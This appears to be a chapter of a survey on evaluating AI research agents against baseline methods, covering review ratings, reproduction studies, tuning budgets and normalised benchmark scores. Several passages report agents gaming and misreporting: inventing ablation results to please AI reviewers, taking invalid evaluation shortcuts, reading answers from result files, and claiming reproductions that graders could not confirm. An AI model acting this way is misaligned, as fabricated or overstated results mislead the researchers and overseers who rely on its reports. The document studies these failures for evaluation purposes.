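Open-ended projects address different questions, so they have no common score, and researchers mostly judge them by reviews from people or language models. Miyai and colleagues also used reviews to compare Jr. AI Scientist with earlier systems, including Intology's Zochi and CycleResearcher, which specialises in writing papers. The reviewer was DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter language model trained on structured reviews, which rates papers from 1 to 10.

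| System | Papers rated | Mean rating | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.50, 3.25 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.50, 4.25 |
| AI Scientist-v1 | 10 | 3.30 | 2.00, 4.25 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 3.00, 5.00 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.00, 5.00 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 5.75 | 5.00, 6.25 |

Miyai and colleagues credit the higher ratings to the use of a baseline paper and its code. The table is weak evidence for this, because the systems differ in many other ways. For example, Jr. AI Scientist had a newer coding agent, and a better agent may produce better research from any starting point.

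The three rated papers were also selected from a set of 18. The full set averaged 5.30, so selection accounts for 0.45 points, a little over a third of the lead over Zochi. Miyai and colleagues point out that the public papers from other systems are often selected too. But all 18 papers build on only three baseline papers, so they provide less evidence than 18 separate projects would.

The writing process may also have raised the ratings, since the agent borrowed from the baseline paper's text and revised its drafts to satisfy other AI reviewers. A baseline paper could thus improve the text without improving the research. Better writing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jr. AI Scientist scored higher than Zochi on soundness and contribution but only tied with it on presentation, at 2.75 out of 4.

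The ratings also may not track quality well. Among the papers that extended LoCoOp, Miyai and colleagues selected one rated 6, while others were rated 6.25 and 6.50. When they checked the higher-rated papers by hand, they found more false numbers and claims in them.

During development, AI reviewers sometimes asked for more thorough ablation studies. The writing agent often responded by inventing results, and the review score went up. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't detect this, because the evidence is in the result files. When the work starts from a baseline paper with code, anyone can at least run the baseline code and the new code to check the main result.

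Other AI reviewers, used by the Agents4Science conference and based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were less favourable. They found the papers from the earlier version of the system technically sound, but the conference rejected them. Miyai and colleagues reply that most of the accepted papers had human help.

The baseline paper plausibly helped, but these ratings don't show how much, because Miyai and colleagues compared finished systems. Measuring its effect would require running the same agent with and without a baseline paper and rating all the results. The better argument for a fixed starting point is that comparing $C$ with $C'$ does not depend on a reviewer's taste.

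### What a fair comparison requires

A fixed baseline makes the result easier to assess only if the evaluator stays the same, both versions get equal resources, and the baseline runs. Systems protect their evaluators in different ways. Jr. AI Scientist relies on an instruction not to change the baseline script. AutoSOTA forbids changes to the evaluation script and makes the agent check its own ideas against that rule. Li and colleagues report that in early experiments their agents used invalid shortcuts more often than expected. AI4AI-Bench and FrontierCS 2 depend less on the agent following instructions, because they run the final evaluator where the agent can't reach it.

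What counts as equal resources depends on the metric. If the metric is speed, a busy processor can make good code look slow. In FrontierCS 2, the agent may use one GPU for development, but the final patch is measured on a separate GPU reserved for the judge. These controls apply to running the finished code, not to finding it, so a win over the baseline does not show that the agent was more efficient than the original authors.

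The baseline has to run, which limits the choice of papers. AutoSOTA dropped most of the papers it tested because they failed to install or exceeded its limit on computing time, and *FML-bench* includes only tasks with a validation run of at most 40 minutes on one GPU. Methods that show a benefit only after weeks of training on hundreds of GPUs need too much computing for this kind of test.

Old code may also need repairs before it runs. AutoSOTA may make these repairs only if it leaves the evaluation and the data split unchanged. The baseline is then partly the system's own work, and a poor repair could lower the score that the new method has to beat. Comparing the repaired code's score with the published one helps to catch this.

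## Which version of the baseline should a new method have to beat?

A baseline method can have several scores. Its paper reports one, re-running the code usually gives another, and careful tuning may give a third. A new method can beat one of these scores but not another, so the claim that an agent "beat the baseline" means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

### One result, five verdicts

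Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 80.0, but an agent gets 78.5 when it re-runs the code. Somebody then tunes the old method's settings, such as the learning rate, with as much effort as the agent spent on its new method, and reaches 79.6. The agent's new method scores 79.3, and the agent's best score before its last edit was 79.1. Another group has since published a method that reaches 82.0.

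| Yardstick | Score to beat | Margin of the new method | What a win shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 80.0 | −0.7 | The new score is higher than the printed one, though the conditions may differ |
| Re-run baseline | 78.5 | +0.8 | The agent's edits raised the score under these conditions |
| Baseline tuned with equal effort | 79.6 | −0.3 | The new method does better than the old one when both get the same attention |
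| Current SOTA | 82.0 | −2.7 | The new method scores higher than any published method |
| Moving record | 79.1 | +0.2 | The latest edit improved on everything the agent had kept so far |

The new method wins two of the five comparisons and loses three, and all five results are correct. The agent's edits raised the score by 0.8 points, but tuning the old method raised it by 1.1, so anyone who already uses the old method would gain more by tuning it than by switching.

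The gap between the published 80.0 and the re-run's 78.5 also needs an explanation. The authors may have reported the best of several runs, in which case 78.5 is the fairer target. Or the re-run may lack an undocumented data preparation step. In that case, the new method's gain might come only from making up for the missing step, and the method might not improve the authors' own setup. The published figure is useful in this second case because a bad re-run can't lower it.

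AutoSOTA measures the original code before the first edit because, Li and colleagues write, published results often differ from what the code produces on another machine. Their results table reports gains over this measured score. They also write that the improved methods surpass the results reported in the papers, but the table does not establish this. In the example above, the re-run falls 1.9% short of the published figure and the new method gains 1.0% on the re-run, so it is still below the published figure. Many of AutoSOTA's gains are small enough for a modest shortfall in the re-run to cancel them. ScientistTwo is stricter in this respect, since its ideas must also beat the published result.

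### Why a re-run can go wrong

A re-run needs the same code version, data and settings that produced the number in the paper. Authors often spread the settings over the paper, the repository instructions and the code comments, and these sometimes give different values.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 complaints that users posted on GitHub about reproducing results from 1,149 machine-learning papers. It sorted them into early crashes, late crashes, wrong setups that caused no crash, and wrong numbers that appeared without a crash. The wrong setups made up 52% to 59% of complaints at every conference studied. They are more dangerous for an automated system than crashes, because they produce a plausible score instead of an error message to work from. The sample includes only papers that drew at least one complaint, so it doesn't show how often research code fails.

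Agents can find some of these problems by reading. In the same study, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex read ICLR 2026 papers and their code without running anything. For 60% of the papers, at least one of its first ten warnings exactly matched a user complaint. However, it exactly matched only 25% of all the complaints, so a system that relied on such a reading would still miss most of the specific faults.

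### How well agents reproduce papers

Agents now do very well if the code is known to work. *CORE-Bench* (2024) contains 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short instruction file, and has to install the software, run the experiment and answer questions about the results. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7% on this level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test, and that several other agents solved 38.

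Better models account for only part of this rise. GPT-5 itself scored 84.6% on the corrected version when it ran in Codex instead of CORE-Agent, the software supplied with the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex. The test also changed. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, where an agent could sometimes read the answer from a results file without reproducing anything.

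CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code had already been confirmed to run, so its scores are weak evidence about the papers that cause the most trouble. Two tests from 2025 require the agent to write the code itself. OpenAI's PaperBench requires agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent in the original tests ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and earned 21% of the available credit. SciReplicate-Bench has 100 smaller tasks, in which a model writes one algorithm from its description in a paper. The best model's code gave correct results on 39% of them. Both figures come from models that are now well over a year old.

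The newest measurement covers both cases. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, took 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and chose one result from each, usually the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released, and gave each agent a budget of computing time that should have been enough. Four agents tried each paper once. The best agent reproduced

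- 41% of the papers if the authors had released code, data and trained models,
- 27% if the agent had to train the model itself,
- 15% if it had to write the code as well.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best rate in the first two groups and Muse Spark 1.2 in the third. The four agents together reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

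In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but its score was too far from the published one. Chance or different hardware may explain some of these misses, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't say how many were the agent's fault because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines. Other failures had clearer causes. In 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released model or file. For seven papers, the released settings differed from the ones in the paper, so even a careful agent could have picked the wrong version.

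These rates probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and ran all four agents in the same very simple software. The results from CORE-Bench suggest that both choices matter. People often fail at this work too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one researcher's long-running effort to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code, which succeeded for 162 of them, or 64%.

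In a much larger trial in the summer of 2026, volunteers used coding agents to check papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The full reproduction rate was low partly because budgets were small. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, and many tests ran at a reduced scale or lacked files.

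An agent's claim that it has reproduced a baseline is poor evidence that it did. In the RECLAIM tests, agents claimed 128 successes, but a separate grading model found only 73 in the logs. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the grading model found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the grading model found. Human graders mostly agreed with the grading model. Agents also have trouble judging other people's work. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that rates the reproducibility of social science papers on a four-point scale. It gave the right rating for 44.6% of 112 papers, the best result in that paper.

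### Weak baselines in human research

Human researchers had this problem long before agents did. A researcher has much more reason to spend weeks tuning their own new method than a rival's. Several groups have re-examined whole areas of research to see how much of the reported progress holds up under a fairer comparison.

In some areas, researchers compared their methods with weak baselines. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared scores from a decade of papers on text retrieval, the technology behind search engines, with those of systems that had entered the original TREC competitions, where the test collections came from. Many papers reported statistically significant gains, but their baselines often scored below the median competition entry, and only a handful of the new methods beat the best automatic entry. Armstrong and colleagues found little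 evidence that retrieval had improved over the decade.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism*, found a similar problem in work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Papers in this area usually claim that a trained model is faster than a standard numerical solver. A fair test has to use an efficient solver and compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time, since almost any solver becomes faster if it may be less accurate. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline by these rules. Some of those 60 methods might still win a fair comparison.

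Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) repeated earlier experiments in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They used an automatic program to tune an old type of language model, the LSTM, and two newer types with better published results. On a standard set of news text, the tuned LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3, where lower is better. Tuning also improved one of the newer types, the recurrent highway network, from its published 65.4 to 62.2, but this was still worse than the tuned LSTM.

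Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to re-run 18 recent neural methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

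In metric learning, where a model learns to place similar images close together, some papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gave old and new methods the same underlying network and the same amount of automatic tuning. Most of the difference disappeared, and the paper calls the real improvement over time marginal at best. Newer papers had often tested a method with a stronger network than the methods it was compared with, and had credited the whole gain to the new training rule.

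Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) still found this problem when they tested ten optimisers, the rules that update a model's internal numbers during training, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Several newer optimisers had been reported to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. They found that tuning a single setting of a commonly copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a small model. With every optimiser carefully tuned, the best newer ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

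These researchers mostly chose areas where they already suspected problems, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common weak baselines are across machine learning. The findings do show that peer reviewers in many areas accepted papers with weak baselines for years, so an agent that takes its baseline from a published paper may be using a weak one.

### What equal tuning involves

A fair comparison gives the old and the new method the same tuning budget $b$, such as a number of trial runs. Let $T_b(M)$ be the test score of method $M$ after the tuner has tried as many settings as the budget allows and kept the one with the best validation score. Write $s(C)$ for the score of the untuned re-run, as before, and call the old method $O$ and the new one $N$. The gain over the re-run then splits into two parts:

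$$T_b(N)-s(C)=\big[T_b(N)-T_b(O)\big]+\big[T_b(O)-s(C)\big].$$

In the example at the start, this is $0.8=-0.3+1.1$. The second bracket is what the old method gains from tuning alone, and comparing the new method with the untuned re-run counts that gain as part of the new method's improvement.

AutoSOTA's results suggest that the second bracket is often above zero, since 41 of its 105 successes changed only parameters. The original authors may have chosen settings that did well on several datasets, while AutoSOTA tuned for one number, so these gains don't necessarily mean the authors neglected their work.

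Most automated systems compare their new method with an untuned baseline. Jr. AI Scientist can make up to 50 attempts in its main stage to beat an unchanged baseline. In AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues give the old and new methods equal running time, but the agent has four hours to develop the new method and nobody spends that time tuning the old one. A possible control is to run the same agent again with the same number of attempts, but let it change only the old method's settings. This would roughly double the computation needed for the search. It would also be a demanding test, because Chi and colleagues cite a study in which standard tuning programs did better than an agent free to rewrite its training code.

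The tuning budget is hard to define. A method with twenty settings needs more trials than a method with two, so giving both the same number of trials favours the simpler one. The old method was also tuned before publication, so an equal budget from that point on gives it a head start. And it isn't always clear where tuning stops. Training for longer is a change of setting, but replacing the loss function produces a different method.

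With language models, knowledge in the prompt can act as hidden tuning. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied systems that improve programs by having a language model rewrite the best ones over many generations. One of them, ShinkaEvolve, comes with a prompt full of expert hints for packing circles into a square. It reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. Three runs are very few, but a rival system tested without the hints would have been at a disadvantage.

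Gideoni and colleagues then tested ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method the same plain prompts and $20 per problem. One simple method had a language model write many programs independently and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve's added complexity brought no clear benefit, though the exact counts could change because cost limited it to one run per problem.

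How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, all three methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. If one method's score on the new version had been compared with another method's score on the old one, the first would have seemed far better, even though the methods did equally well on each version.

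Researchers who claim that a new method is better than an old one should therefore tune both equally. If a laboratory only wants a higher score from its own code, the re-run baseline is enough, because it doesn't matter whether the gain came from a new idea or a better learning rate.

### Baselines that stay and records that move

Apart from the current SOTA and the moving record, the baselines discussed so far stay fixed once measured. A record changes each time someone beats it. The best-known example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight GPUs as quickly as possible, usually starting from the latest record's code. The original baseline took 45 minutes to train, and by mid-2025 the record was under three minutes.

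Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, uses the same principle with an agent as the only entrant. The agent edits one training file, trains a small model for five minutes and checks the score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and the next attempt has to beat the new version. Otherwise, the agent reverts to the previous version.

A record that is updated with each improvement stays hard to beat. By the time the speedrun was down to three minutes, most of the easy savings were gone, and a 5% improvement meant saving nine seconds, compared with more than two minutes at the start. An entrant could no longer succeed by fixing an obvious weakness in the original code. If the baseline is fixed, every new agent can still find that same weakness.

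Fixed baselines also go out of date. LoCoOp, one of the methods Jr. AI Scientist had to beat, dates from 2023, and other groups had published better methods by the time the system ran. A newer language model may have been trained on those later papers, so its improvement could be copied from them. But a fixed baseline keeps scores comparable. If two agents improve the same code by 2% and 5% a year apart, under the same conditions, a reader can compare the results directly. If the baseline is instead updated to the best published method, the later agent starts from better code and may get less credit even if its work is better.

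In ScientistTwo's repeated run on tokenization, the two ways of counting give very different results. Nam and colleagues measured each of the three gains against the previous version. The last version beat the one before it, which held the record, by 8.2%. If the gains multiply, it is also about 32% better than the human method in the original paper. A report needs both figures to show the latest gain and the total improvement.

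More seriously, a moving record can preserve earlier mistakes. Suppose an early edit leaks information from the test data into training. The score jumps, so the system keeps the edit and builds every later version on it. Both versions in each new comparison then contain the leak, so the comparison is fair in a narrow sense but will never reveal it. A lucky score can also block later improvements. If a version whose true score is 78.7 happens to score 79.1, the system will reject a real improvement that scores 79.0.

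AutoSOTA partly guards against this by keeping both baselines. It records the score of the untouched code as iteration 0 and moves a label called `_best` to each new version that sets a record, so anyone can compare the final version with both the original and the version just before it. This works only if the original code still runs, so it helps to save the whole software environment along with the score. For example, a speedrun record from 2024 is hard to compare with one from 2026 if the old code has to run on new software that makes it faster.

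## How is an improvement turned into a score?

Suppose a baseline method classifies 98% of the test images correctly and a new method classifies 99%. The improvement can be described as a gain of one percentage point, a relative rise in accuracy of about 1% (1/98), or a 50% cut in errors, from two images in a hundred to one. All three figures are correct, so an author can report whichever sounds best.

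Write $s$ for the baseline's score, $s'$ for the new score and $s^*$ for the best possible value. The three figures are then the raw gain, the relative gain, and the share of the remaining distance that the new method closes:

$$s'-s,\qquad \frac{s'-s}{s},\qquad \frac{s'-s}{s^*-s}.$$

### Averaging percentages of unlike things

The relative gain depends on how the metric is defined. Cutting a program's runtime from 10 seconds to 5 is a 50% gain if the metric is time and a 100% gain if the metric is speed.

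A percentage improvement also makes sense only if a score of zero means "nothing", which isn't true of every metric. Bespoke Labs, a company that runs its own benchmark of optimisation tasks, reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 70.67% accuracy on a task about bird images and 41.28 decibels on one about speeding up a video generator. Decibels here measure image fidelity on a logarithmic scale, so adding three halves the squared error but raises a score of 41.28 by only 7%.

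AutoSOTA's average gain combines percentage gains from 105 papers. In the paper on moral values, the correlation rose from 0.4577 to 0.4970, which is a relative gain of 8.6%, or 7.2% of the distance to a perfect correlation. The repaired FR-Spec code produced 13.4% more tokens per second, which is about 12% less time per token. The choice of measure makes little difference in these two cases, but it matters a great deal in the route-planning paper, where AutoSOTA's threshold was a 2% smaller gap to the best known routes. The baseline's routes were already within 1% of the best known, so meeting that threshold would shorten them by only about 0.02%.

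Each of these percentages is clear enough within its own paper, but their average of 7.5% is much harder to interpret, because other equally correct ways of writing the metrics would give a different average.

### A scale from useless to perfect

The ten tasks of AI4AI-Bench have ten different metrics, including perplexity, solve rate and a rating of how attractive an image looks. Chi and colleagues wanted a graded score instead of a count of how often an agent beat the baseline, because a count treats a narrow failure like a complete one. They also expect people to use such benchmarks to train agents by reinforcement learning, and an agent learns slowly if most of its attempts score zero.

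Their score uses three reference points for each task, in the metric's own units:

- $x_\perp$, the score of an uninformative model, one that knows nothing about the task;
- $x_b$, the score of the re-run baseline;
- $x^*$, the best value the metric can take.

A function $\varphi$ first converts the metric so that higher is better and equal steps count as equal progress. For most metrics it changes nothing, or only reverses the sign. Writing $\phi_\perp$, $\phi_b$ and $\phi^*$ for the converted reference points, the score of a result $x$ is

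$$\sigma(x)=\begin{cases}0.1\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\phi_\perp}{\phi_b-\phi_\perp}, & \varphi(x)\le\phi_b,\\[2ex] 0.1+0.9\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\phi_b}{\phi^*-\phi_b}, & \varphi(x)>\phi_b.\end{cases}$$

An uninformative model scores 0, the baseline scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. The formula limits scores to this range, and an attempt that returns no model also scores 0.

The reward model task shows how results below the baseline are scored. The task is to predict which of two answers people prefer. Random guessing is right 50% of the time and scores 0, while the baseline is right 74.9% of the time and scores 0.1. One version of GPT-5.6 Terra's code reached 66.9%, which is 68% of the way from guessing to the baseline, so it scored 0.068. A version by Claude Sonnet 5 reached 38.3%, which is worse than guessing, so it scored 0.

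The pruning task shows why the conversion matters. Pruning deletes part of a model to make it smaller, in this case about 70% of the weights of a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. The original code leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4, which means it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 53 equally likely words. One agent's code brought this down to 16.2. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, so on the plain scale the agent closed

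$$\frac{53.4-16.2}{53.4-1}=71\%$$

of the distance. But perplexity is the exponential of a more basic quantity, cross-entropy, and other tasks in the benchmark use a metric closely related to cross-entropy. Chi and colleagues therefore set $\varphi(x)=-\log x$ for perplexity, which gives

$$\frac{\log 53.4-\log 16.2}{\log 53.4-\log 1}=\frac{3.98-2.79}{3.98}=30\%.$$

The score is $0.1+0.9\times0.30=0.37$. Without the logarithm it would have been 0.74, for the same program.

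Taking the logarithm of perplexity makes every halving count the same, whether from 50 to 25 or from 4 to 2. Without it, a model could get most of the score by going from a terrible perplexity to a mediocre one.

An agent's score can rise much further above the baseline than it can fall below it. An agent that ruins the model loses at most 0.1 compared with leaving the code alone, and an agent that closes 11% of the distance to the optimum gains the same amount. One moderate success can offset a complete failure, so a mean above 0.1 doesn't show that agents usually improve the code.

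### What the agents scored, and how much one puzzle matters

In August 2026, Chi and colleagues tested six models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and Kimi K3. Most ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. This made 29 configurations, and each tried all ten tasks once.

The mean score over the 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best model, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The mean rose with effort, from 0.094 at the lowest level to 0.196 at the highest. Spending more money did not reliably raise the score. A typical Opus 5 configuration cost $181, less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second.

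Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, so the agents often made the code worse. The median score, calculated from the published table, is about 0.11, so a typical attempt roughly matched the original code. A minority of large gains pulled the mean up.

Many of those large gains come from the Sokoban task, called RAGEN after its repository. The original code trains a language model by trial and error, and the trained model solves 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. Five attempts reached a perfect score and a sixth came within 0.002 of it.

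Leaving out this task lowers the overall mean from 0.166 to 0.146 and changes the ranking.

| Model | Mean over ten tasks | Mean without Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | 0.148 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | 0.126 |

Without Sokoban, Kimi K3 moves ahead of Sol, and Luna moves ahead of Terra. Kimi K3 ran only at its highest effort level, which slightly favours it in the comparison, but without Sokoban it also beats Sol's highest level. Sokoban also explains most of Opus 5's odd drop from an average of 0.288 at medium effort to 0.190 at the second-highest level. Its Sokoban score fell from 1.000 to 0.144 between those levels, which accounts for 0.086 of the 0.098 difference.

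Pruning affects the overall mean nearly as much. The mean would be 0.1 if every attempt had just matched its baseline, and these two tasks together account for about 70% of the excess over 0.1. The other eight tasks average 0.124, and on four of them the average attempt scored below the baseline.

The Sokoban results are still real, since teaching by example was a good idea and the agents came up with it themselves. But Sokoban is the only one of the tasks with an optimum that agents can reach. A perplexity of 1 would require the pruned model to predict every word of ordinary text with certainty, which no language model can do. In the task on averaging image models, one agent compared five ways of combining the 72 models it was given, and none got much above 70% on its sample of images. The best final result on that task was 70.1%, up from 68.6%, which scored 0.143 and may be close to the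 best anyone can do with those models. On Sokoban, an attempt that solved 21% of the puzzles got almost the same score, 0.144, though other attempts solved all of them.

### A scale that depends on the other entrants

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses baseline papers only for comparison. It gives agents a problem, a dataset and a metric for each of 20 tasks taken from 17 machine-learning papers, but no baseline code. It then compares the agents' results with the best published figure the team could find for each task. In February 2026, agents using models that were already dated, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, beat the published figure on four tasks and fell short on sixteen.

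On this benchmark's scale, 1 is the state of the art and 0 is the weakest valid solution. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, write out the formula:

$$NS=\frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s^{\min})}{\phi(s^{\text{sota}})-\phi(s^{\min})},\qquad \phi(s)=-\log_{10}|s-s^{\text{opt}}|.$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score, $s^{\text{opt}}$ the best possible value, $s^{\text{sota}}$ the published figure, and $s^{\min}$ the worst score that any agent obtained on the task. The function $\phi$ measures how far a result is from perfect, again on a logarithmic scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy therefore counts as much as going from 80% to 90%, because each halves the error rate.

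Suppose the published accuracy is 0.90, the optimum is 1, and an agent gets 0.80. If the worst agent got 0.50, the score is

$$\frac{-\log_{10}0.2+\log_{10}0.5}{-\log_{10}0.1+\log_{10}0.5}=\frac{0.398}{0.699}=0.57.$$

If another entrant had an accuracy of only 0.10, the 0.5 in the formula would become 0.9, and the same agent's score would rise to 0.68 with no change in its accuracy. A result above the state of the art would instead score lower. For example, the score for an accuracy of 0.95 would fall from 1.43 to 1.32.

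A very weak entrant pushes everyone else's scores towards 1. This doesn't change the agents' ranking on that task, but it can change their ranking by average score over several tasks. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same worst scores. AI4AI-Bench avoids this problem by setting its zero point from the metric.

At the other end of the scale, a perfect result gets an infinite score, because it has no errors and the logarithm of zero is infinite. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports scores for a newer research agent on the same benchmark. On a task that involves working out which noun a pronoun refers to, the published figure was 0.962 and the agent averaged 0.995. At least one of its runs was perfect, so the normalised score for the task is infinite. According to *AIRA_2*, this is "usually due to unfair solutions", so the highest-scoring runs most need checking.

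In August 2026, Foster and colleagues reported an average of 0.684 for an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The average rose to 0.711 when a language model compared 15 possible changes at each step and chose which one to run, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments first. Both versions matched the original agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

Because the normalised score uses a logarithm, 0.684 does not mean 68% of the way to the published accuracy. In the example with a worst score of 0.50, a normalised score of 0.684 corresponds to an accuracy of 83.4%, and 0.729 to 84.5%. The difference looks larger on the benchmark's scale than in a results table.

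### Dividing by the whole range of the metric

*FML-bench* uses the simplest of the three formulas. For a metric where higher is better, the normalised improvement is

$$\hat p=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s'-s}{|s^*-w|}\right),$$

where $s'$ is the agent's score, $s$ is the baseline's, and $s^*$ and $w$ are the best and worst values the metric can take. For accuracy the range is 1, so $\hat p$ is just the raw gain. Any result below the baseline counts as 0.

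Two tasks from the benchmark show how much the score depends on the formula. In one, a model learns to sort images into 100 classes from 200 labelled examples, and the baseline's accuracy is 7.9%. In the other, a model recognises everyday objects in different kinds of picture, such as photographs and clip art, and the baseline's accuracy is 86.3%. The table shows the best agent's average result on each task.

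| Measure | Few labels: 7.9% to 14.6% | Different pictures: 86.3% to 87.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 6.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 85% | 1.6% |
| Share of errors removed | 7% | 10% |
| Score in *FML-bench* | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Score under AI4AI-Bench's formula | 0.165 | 0.192 |

The first gain is nearly five times as large as the second on one benchmark's scale and somewhat smaller on the other's.

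The main experiment, from May 2026, compared the search strategies of six research agents on 18 tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and tried each task three times. More complicated search strategies did not reliably give better results. AI Scientist-v2, which explores a tree of possible programs and keeps a journal of what it has tried, had the highest mean score at 0.193, but Autoresearch, which keeps only the edits that raise the score, got 0.192. AIDE got 0.178, OpenEvolve got 0.151, and the first AI Scientist and AIRA both got 0.132.

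Autoresearch did best on the nine tasks where small edits often helped, but came sixth of seven agents on the nine where they rarely did. In response to this pattern, the researchers built the remaining agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts like Autoresearch and switches to a broader search when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208. This is encouraging, but the test was not very independent, because the researchers used the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea and calibrated one of the agent's settings for each task using the earlier runs.

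Three of the 18 metrics have no worst value. For these, the benchmark divides the improvement by the distance from the baseline to the optimum, which makes large scores much easier to get. One of the three is for machine unlearning, in which a model has to forget certain training data. The agents scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on this task, and it made up 41% of the first AI Scientist's total. The researchers warn that the mean mixes different scales, but the leaders remain nearly tied without the three tasks, with AI Scientist-v2 at about 0.161 and Autoresearch at about 0.162.

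The benchmark also reports a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which an agent's raw result was strictly better. Changing the scale can't affect a win rate, because only the order of the results matters. In the seven-agent comparison, OpenEvolve had a higher win rate than AIDE, 52.8% against 49.4%, but its mean was lower and its wins were smaller. A win rate doesn't measure the size of a gain, and it changes when another agent joins the comparison.

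### What a mean hides

Benchmarks treat bad results very differently.

| Benchmark | Result worse than the yardstick | Run with no valid result |
|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |
| AIRS-Bench | 0 to 1 | 0, the same as the weakest valid result |
| *FML-bench* | 0 | Not counted as a valid step in the search |
| *NatureBench* | Negative, with no lower limit | −1 |

The last of these, *NatureBench* (2026), tests whether coding agents can match the published state of the art on 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The best of twelve agents did so on fewer than half. Most results were modestly below the published one, but a few shortfalls became enormous after normalisation and pulled every agent's mean far below its median. In AI4AI-Bench, a few successes pull the mean up instead. Part of this difference comes from the formulas, since NatureBench's scale has no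 lower limit, while AI4AI-Bench's lets bad results lower the mean only slightly.

*FML-bench* scores any result worse than the baseline as zero improvement. This suits a user who compares the new code with the old every time, because they can keep the old code if the new code is worse, and lose only time and computing. Users who don't check could end up with the worse code, so it is more useful for them to know how often the agent finishes and how often its code is worse. In AI4AI-Bench, 19 of the 290 attempts returned no model, and another 105 returned one worse than the baseline.

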